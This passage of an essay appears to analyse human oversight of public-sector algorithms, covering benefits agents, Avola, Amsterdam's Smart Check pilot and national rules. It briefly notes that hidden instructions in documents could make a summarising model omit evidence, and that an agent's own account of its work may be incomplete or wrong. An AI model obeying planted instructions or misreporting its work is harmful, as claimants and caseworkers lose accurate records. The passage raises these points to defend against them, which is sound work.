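Summaries can also remove the independent information that makes review useful. Colorado's child-protection teams could compare the score with the allegation they had read. If one model had summarised everything, they would have had nothing to compare its summary with.

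An agency can reduce these risks by having the official read at least one key document, such as the claimant's own statement, before reading the summary. It can also require each summary to list conflicting records, missing documents and evidence in the claimant's favour. Experienced staff should compare a random sample of summaries with the files and count omissions separately from false statements. As in Bicakci's design for grant applications, the agency should also search the documents for hidden instructions, which could make the model leave something out.

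Many summaries may fall outside current rules. Under the US memorandum M-25-21, for example, an agency could argue that a summary is background reading rather than a principal basis for the decision, even if the official read nothing else.

An agent is software that carries out a task in many steps. In a benefits office it might search several databases, compare records, request documents, draft a letter and send it. If it took 40 steps per claim and handled 200 claims a week, checking all 8,000 steps at a minute each would take 133 hours. Checking none would be dangerous, because even if each step were right 99 per cent of the time and errors were independent, about a third of claims would contain at least one error.

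People should therefore concentrate on the steps that have consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and the agent's action, and recommends controlling what an agent may do at the moment it acts. In the benefits example, "July income above the limit" is an output, choosing to treat the claim as suspicious is a decision, and suspending the payment is an action. The agency could let the agent search and draft freely but require a caseworker's approval before it suspends a payment or changes an official record.

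The caseworker also needs a record of how the agent reached its result. The same book proposes a trail from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. This would let her see that the agent took the July figure from the tax data and never opened the payslips. The system should log each step automatically, because an agent's own account of its work may be incomplete or wrong. A separate team could search records from many cases for patterns, such as agents that stop looking for evidence sooner in immigrants' cases.

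Records are mostly useful after an action has been taken, so they cannot replace prior approval of actions that could cause harm. But if staff had to approve too many actions, their review would become nominal again. DWP's promise that staff will make all the decisions is reasonably clear for the model it is testing in 2026, which only selects claims for review. If an agent did the casework, DWP would also have to specify which of the agent's many steps count as decisions.

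### Green's doubts about better oversight

Green doubts that improvements like these can make human oversight work, partly because reviewers have so often failed in experiments. Results were better in Allegheny County and Colorado, but researchers measured those arrangements as a whole, so nobody knows how much each feature contributed. Most of the measures described here have had no comparable trial with public officials, so an agency that adopts them without testing them won't know whether they work.

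He also objects that human oversight makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable, and better reviewers could make this worse by giving an agency a more convincing excuse. The figures for MiDAS support his objection. If 93 of every 100 accusations were false, reviewers who kept all 7 correct ones would have to reject every false one to get the error rate below 10 per cent, because one false accusation among eight is 12.5 per cent. No realistic review can do that, so the agency would have to replace the system. His objection is weaker for a useful but incomplete algorithm, such as Colorado's score.

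Finally, he fears that oversight shifts responsibility from leaders and vendors to front-line staff. Training and second reviewers do not prevent this by themselves, and a detailed review procedure can give managers more rules to accuse a caseworker of breaking. Legal duties on the organisation are a better remedy. If the law required the hypothetical agency to provide payslips and protected time, and its caseworker had neither, a court or an auditor could hold the agency responsible for the wrongful suspension.

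## How the parts work together

Most safeguards depend on information that somebody else holds. For example, a court could hold the hypothetical benefits agency responsible for the wrongful suspension only if someone proved that its caseworker had no payslips and too little time. That proof would have to come from records of what he saw and how long he spent on the file, which an auditor would also want.

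### What each safeguard needs from the others

Appeals reveal errors that an agency's own monitoring misses, but they are a poor measure of how many errors there are. If caseworkers wrongly suspend 30 of 120 payments in a week, and only five of those 30 claimants appeal and win, counting successful appeals gives an error rate of about 4 per cent instead of the true 25 per cent. Appeals also miss overpayments, because nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received. But if four of the five successful claimants had an employer who reported wages late, their appeals would reveal a fault that the agency could not see in its weekly totals.

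The appeals officer who notices this has to tell several people for the discovery to be useful. Data staff need to correct the records the model will learn from. Auditors can search the override logs for similar claimants who never appealed and count them. The agency's lawyers need that count to advise whether the wage data are good enough evidence to suspend anyone. During Robodebt, this exchange failed at the first step because each tribunal ruling against averaging affected only one person's debt.

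Caseworkers also need to know about the fault, in terms they can act on. A general warning that a model might discriminate made no difference to the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. An instruction to open the payslips whenever one month shows no pay and the next shows double is more likely to help, because it describes the error and identifies the document needed to check for it.

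Auditors depend more than anyone else on records kept by other people. Galdón-Clavell notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are still rare, and missing records limited her own audit in Barcelona. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. These logs may not include a caseworker's reasons, and six months can be too short, as with Robodebt, where the first Federal Court challenge came about four years after the scheme began.

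Regulators also need information from each other. An equality body may know about discrimination but have no access to the software, while the authority that supervises AI products has access but may know little about discrimination. The Digital Omnibus changed how the two cooperate, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows. Originally, bodies that protect fundamental rights could demand documents about many high-risk systems themselves. Now they must go through the supervisory authority, which has to obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. The two must also share information, and the rights body can ask for a technical test if the documents do not settle the question.

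The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, lists this article among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakened or complicated. The extra step could cause delay, but the new duty to share information may help small equality bodies that would not have known which documents to request.

### Who can suspend a system

Information is of little use if nobody who receives it can stop the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the AI Act requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay. American federal agencies, by contrast, must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply with the required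 practices, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

Under the European rule, an agency has to judge the evidence against its own system, which will be easier if it has decided beforehand what evidence would be enough. Suppose the benefits agency can tolerate mistakes in 10 per cent of suspensions. Experienced staff re-examine a random 100 suspensions a month, and the agency has decided to switch off the model if they find 16 or more mistakes. While the true error rate is 10 per cent, chance alone would produce that many about once in 25 months. If the rate rose to 20 per cent, the agency would have an 87 per cent chance of noticing in the first month.

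A system should be stopped without waiting for a monthly sample if lawyers advise that the statute does not allow its method, as they did in Australia in 2014. The same is true if a data source fails and nobody knows which cases it has affected.

The agency also needs to decide who may intervene. A caseworker should be able to hold back a single suspension, and a named official should be able to stop the whole system the same day. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It calls instead for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening and a way to escalate problems. The official should not be the person who promised the savings. Somebody outside the agency needs a similar power in case the official does nothing. Austria's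 data protection authority used such a power against AMAS, though the courts later disagreed about whether it was right to do so.

Stopping a system can also do harm. If the benefits agency switches off its fraud flags, payments continue, but if it switched off the software that calculates payments, claimants would get nothing unless it had another way to pay them. Past decisions also remain in force until someone corrects them. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, describes how Amazon abandoned a biased hiring tool without an independent audit or a published account of what had gone wrong. It contrasts this with the Dutch childcare scandal, after which official investigations left a record that others could check. An agency that suspends a model should therefore find the people the model has already harmed and publish what it learns.

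### Tracing a failure through the whole system

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such failures before they happen. The American engineer Nancy Leveson developed it for safety engineering in fields such as aviation. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed, whereas older methods focus on parts that might break or people who might make mistakes.

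Control here means that a person, program or institution gives instructions to whatever is below it and receives feedback. A thermostat that reads too low will overheat a house even if the rest of it works. Similarly, managers who never hear about successful appeals will keep a bad threshold.

de Troya and colleagues applied the method to Avola, the Dutch program that encodes the conditions for welfare benefits. They worked with eight people from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates between residents and the city, and two civil society organisations. The analysis has four steps:

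1. Identify the losses to prevent. For Avola, these are that an eligible person gets no benefits, that the system gets worse without anyone correcting it, and that a person cannot contest a decision.
2. Map who controls what and who reports to whom. The researchers drew a first map, mainly from the city's public register, and six of the participants corrected and extended it.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. A person may fail to act when it is necessary, act when it is not, or act too early or too late. Here, a caseworker might approve a recommendation that is wrong.
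4. Work out scenarios in which such an action leads to a loss.

What participants added to the map depended on their work. Municipal staff added the aldermen, the politicians who approve Avola after hearing about its risk assessments. Civil society staff added routes for complaints and asked whether the assessments still applied to the current version of the software. Someone from the ombudsman's office raised the possibility that became the first scenario.

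In that scenario, Avola checks an applicant against official databases, but the data are out of date and the check fails. The caseworker trusts the result because Avola seems only to apply the law, unlike a model that learns from data. If he disagreed, he might have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to examine. He accepts the recommendation and refuses benefits to an eligible person.

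The person complains, but complaints go back to the caseworker responsible for the case, who might correct this one decision. But the city does not track Avola's errors and may not analyse complaints together, so nobody would notice if twenty people had the same problem. The company that built Avola would then never hear that anything needs to change.

If the person goes to the ombudsman, the city can supply its fundamental rights assessment, which mentions "legal tests" before the launch but doesn't describe them. When asked about errors, the city wrote that they happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. This would be weak evidence for a court, and it was also weak evidence for the aldermen if the assessment was all they had when they approved the system.

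The person in this scenario formally has a human reviewer, a complaints procedure, an ombudsman and access to the courts. Each fails because information that exists, or could easily be collected, does not reach whoever needs it. The remedies are therefore inexpensive. The city could show caseworkers the date of each record, send complaints to someone other than the original caseworker, and count complaints by cause.

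The scenario is hypothetical. de Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and STPA identifies ways a system can fail without estimating how often they occur. No developers, applicants or people who use Avola in daily casework took part. Ombudsman staff doubted that maps suited their work, and one remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. STPA is therefore best used to decide what to measure. A random sample of Avola's decisions would then show how often stale data causes problems.

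### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had far more safeguards than the city that uses Avola, and its experience shows how safeguards can affect one another. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to do this first screening, with the aim of fewer, more accurate investigations. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

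The developers chose a type of model whose predictions people can follow and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. They gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender and nationality. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

In the autumn of 2021, the team first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people, including welfare recipients and their advocates. After the Council commented, the team removed variables that could introduce bias, including age. In March 2022 the Council nevertheless advised the city to stop the project. It argued that analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a platform where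 the city describes its projects, the Council also objected to the lack of democratic control over such algorithms.

The city continued, and in May 2022 it tested the model on about eleven months of applications and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They had a different bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The developers then adjusted the training data until the nationality gap in the model's wrongful flags had almost disappeared.

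According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an automatic translation of the city's public entry, the city planned for one employee to check each flag in the pilot, a second to investigate and a third to make the decision. Staff would also have training and written instructions to counter automation bias. But each of them would see only one application at a time, which makes bias hard to notice.

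Members of the elected city council learned about the pilot in March 2023. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote. The city says the pilot began in April, while Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot.

The accounts also disagree about the results. Using the city's figures, Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, detection of faulty applications hardly improved, and the bias reversed, now working against women and Dutch applicants. The city says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports adds that a higher threshold could easily have reduced the number of flags, though the threshold would not explain the new bias.

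It is hard to say who is right. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworkers' decisions from the same months to compare it with. The sample was also small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and half were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, which is the 22 per cent difference that Lighthouse Reports found. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A randomised trial with more applicants would have given the city a better answer.

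The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year to improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024, after a technical session about the evaluation.

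### Success or expensive failure

There is a good case that the safeguards worked. Amsterdam looked for bias before the model affected anyone, then ran a small pilot and watched the results. When the evidence was doubtful, an elected politician stopped the project within months of the pilot, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years. Amsterdam also gave journalists the code and ran their tests on its own data, which few governments have done.

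The less flattering reading is that the city took 20 months and a live pilot to reach the conclusion welfare recipients had reached in March 2022. Flags in the pilot had real consequences for applicants. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and IJmker recalls a colleague saying the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person. Afterwards the city went back to its caseworkers, although its own test had found them biased. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

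Both readings fit the facts, because the safeguards addressed different questions and the city took those questions in an expensive order. Tests and the pilot could show whether the model was accurate and even-handed, but they couldn't settle the Participation Council's question of whether the city should profile applicants at all. Under Green's institutional oversight, elected councillors would have voted on that question before the pilot. They might have approved profiling, though de Koning doubts that the Participation Council would ever have agreed. The city would then have had a political decision behind it or, if councillors had voted no, saved much of the money.

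Better safeguards later in the process would probably not have changed recipients' minds. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. The EU's AI Act does not oblige anyone to ask recipients for their views. Its recital on impact assessments, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, states only that deployers "could involve" stakeholders.

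In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. Until a new system was ready, the city would consult organisations that represent recipients, but no regulation would specify how it had to do so.

### What five governments require

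The table compares the main rules that apply to government algorithms. An asterisk marks duties that begin on 2 December 2027.

| | Human role | Before use | During use | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Review on request after a significant automated decision | Rights impact assessment for most high-risk systems* | Monitoring, logs and suspension* | Registration, and notice to people affected* |
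| **UK** | Review on request after a significant automated decision | Reasonable steps to check for bias | Equality duty continues | Departments' records of their tools |
| **Canada (federal)** | A person makes the final decision at high impact levels | Published impact assessment and tests; peer review from level II | Monitoring of outcomes | Assessments and a register |
| **US (federal)** | Suitable oversight; review and appeal where appropriate | Testing and an impact assessment | Monitoring; end use if non-compliant | Summaries of most waivers |
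| **Australia (federal)** | Legal framework in preparation | Legal framework in preparation | Legal framework in preparation | Privacy policies must cover automated decisions from 10 December 2026 |

The EU has the longest list of rules, but most of them are not yet in effect. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities. The Canadian and American rules in the table bind only federal bodies, but counties and cities run many of the systems that matter most to people, such as Allegheny County's screening tool.

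These governments mostly require each safeguard separately. A department can complete an impact assessment, train its reviewers and hear appeals without comparing what it learned from each. The EU comes closest to connecting them, because its rules require deployers to report risks and authorities to share information.

### Objections to combining safeguards

When many people check a system, each may rely on the others. Suppose one team catches 80 per cent of faults. Two such teams working independently would catch 96 per cent. But if each team relaxes because it knows about the other, and catches only 60 per cent, together they would catch 84 per cent, only slightly more than one careful team. Three bodies approved Smart Check, and none of them was accountable for the pilot.

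An agency can divide the work among many people and still make one official responsible for the whole system, with a named owner for every check. Groot Wassink, for example, answered for Smart Check in public, regardless of who had advised him. An STPA map helps with assigning responsibility because it makes it easy to spot a box without an owner or an arrow that carries no information.

Others complain that the checks duplicate each other. For Smart Check, Amsterdam completed separate assessments of data protection, AI, human rights and information security, and used an ethical guide. Much of the description in these documents is presumably the same. EU law lets deployers avoid some of this duplication. The European Commission's *Article 27* page explains that a deployer may reuse earlier assessments in similar cases, and that if a data protection assessment already meets some of the requirements,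 the rights assessment only has to complement it. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the Omnibus gives deployers further leeway.

EDRi rightly worries that agencies will use cross-references as a shortcut and consider only data protection. A privacy lawyer would ask whether the hypothetical agency may use wage data, but might not ask why a manager set the fraud threshold according to how many claims the staff could handle. The agency could write one shared description of the system and still require each specialist to answer the questions in their own field.

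Small agencies have a stronger complaint, because they would take longer to recover the cost of a similar project. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients. If its projected savings of €2.4 million a year had been realistic, they would have covered the project's cost in a few months. At the same rate, a town with 1,000 recipients might save about €69,000 a year and would need almost eight years to recover that cost. The city that uses Avola lacked the capacity to involve residents in its assessment, and de Troya and colleagues ask outside critics not to mistake such shortages for bad faith.

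Such a town could join other towns to buy a tested product, or do without one. For a program that applies fixed rules, the town might need only a named person in charge, a yearly check by hand of a sample of decisions, and a list of complaints sorted by cause. These measures would have been enough to reveal the repeated errors that nobody notices in the Avola scenario. A town that cannot manage even this should not let a machine-learning model choose whom to investigate.

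The remaining objection is that checks cause delay. In an October 2023 letter about the findings of the city's audit office, Amsterdam's executive wrote that giving up algorithms was neither possible nor desirable. Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) mentions cars that scan number plates to check parking payments, and early help for people with problem debts. Requiring a Smart Check procedure for a parking scanner would waste time, so the checks should depend on how a mistake would affect people.

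For high-stakes systems, some of the delay is avoidable. Lawyers and elected councillors can consider whether a use is acceptable before anyone builds a model. Technical tests can then use past applications, as Amsterdam's did in 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The delay also depends on the task. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. If that model flagged someone by mistake, the person might lose only the time it takes to read a letter, so the city could reasonably try it much sooner.
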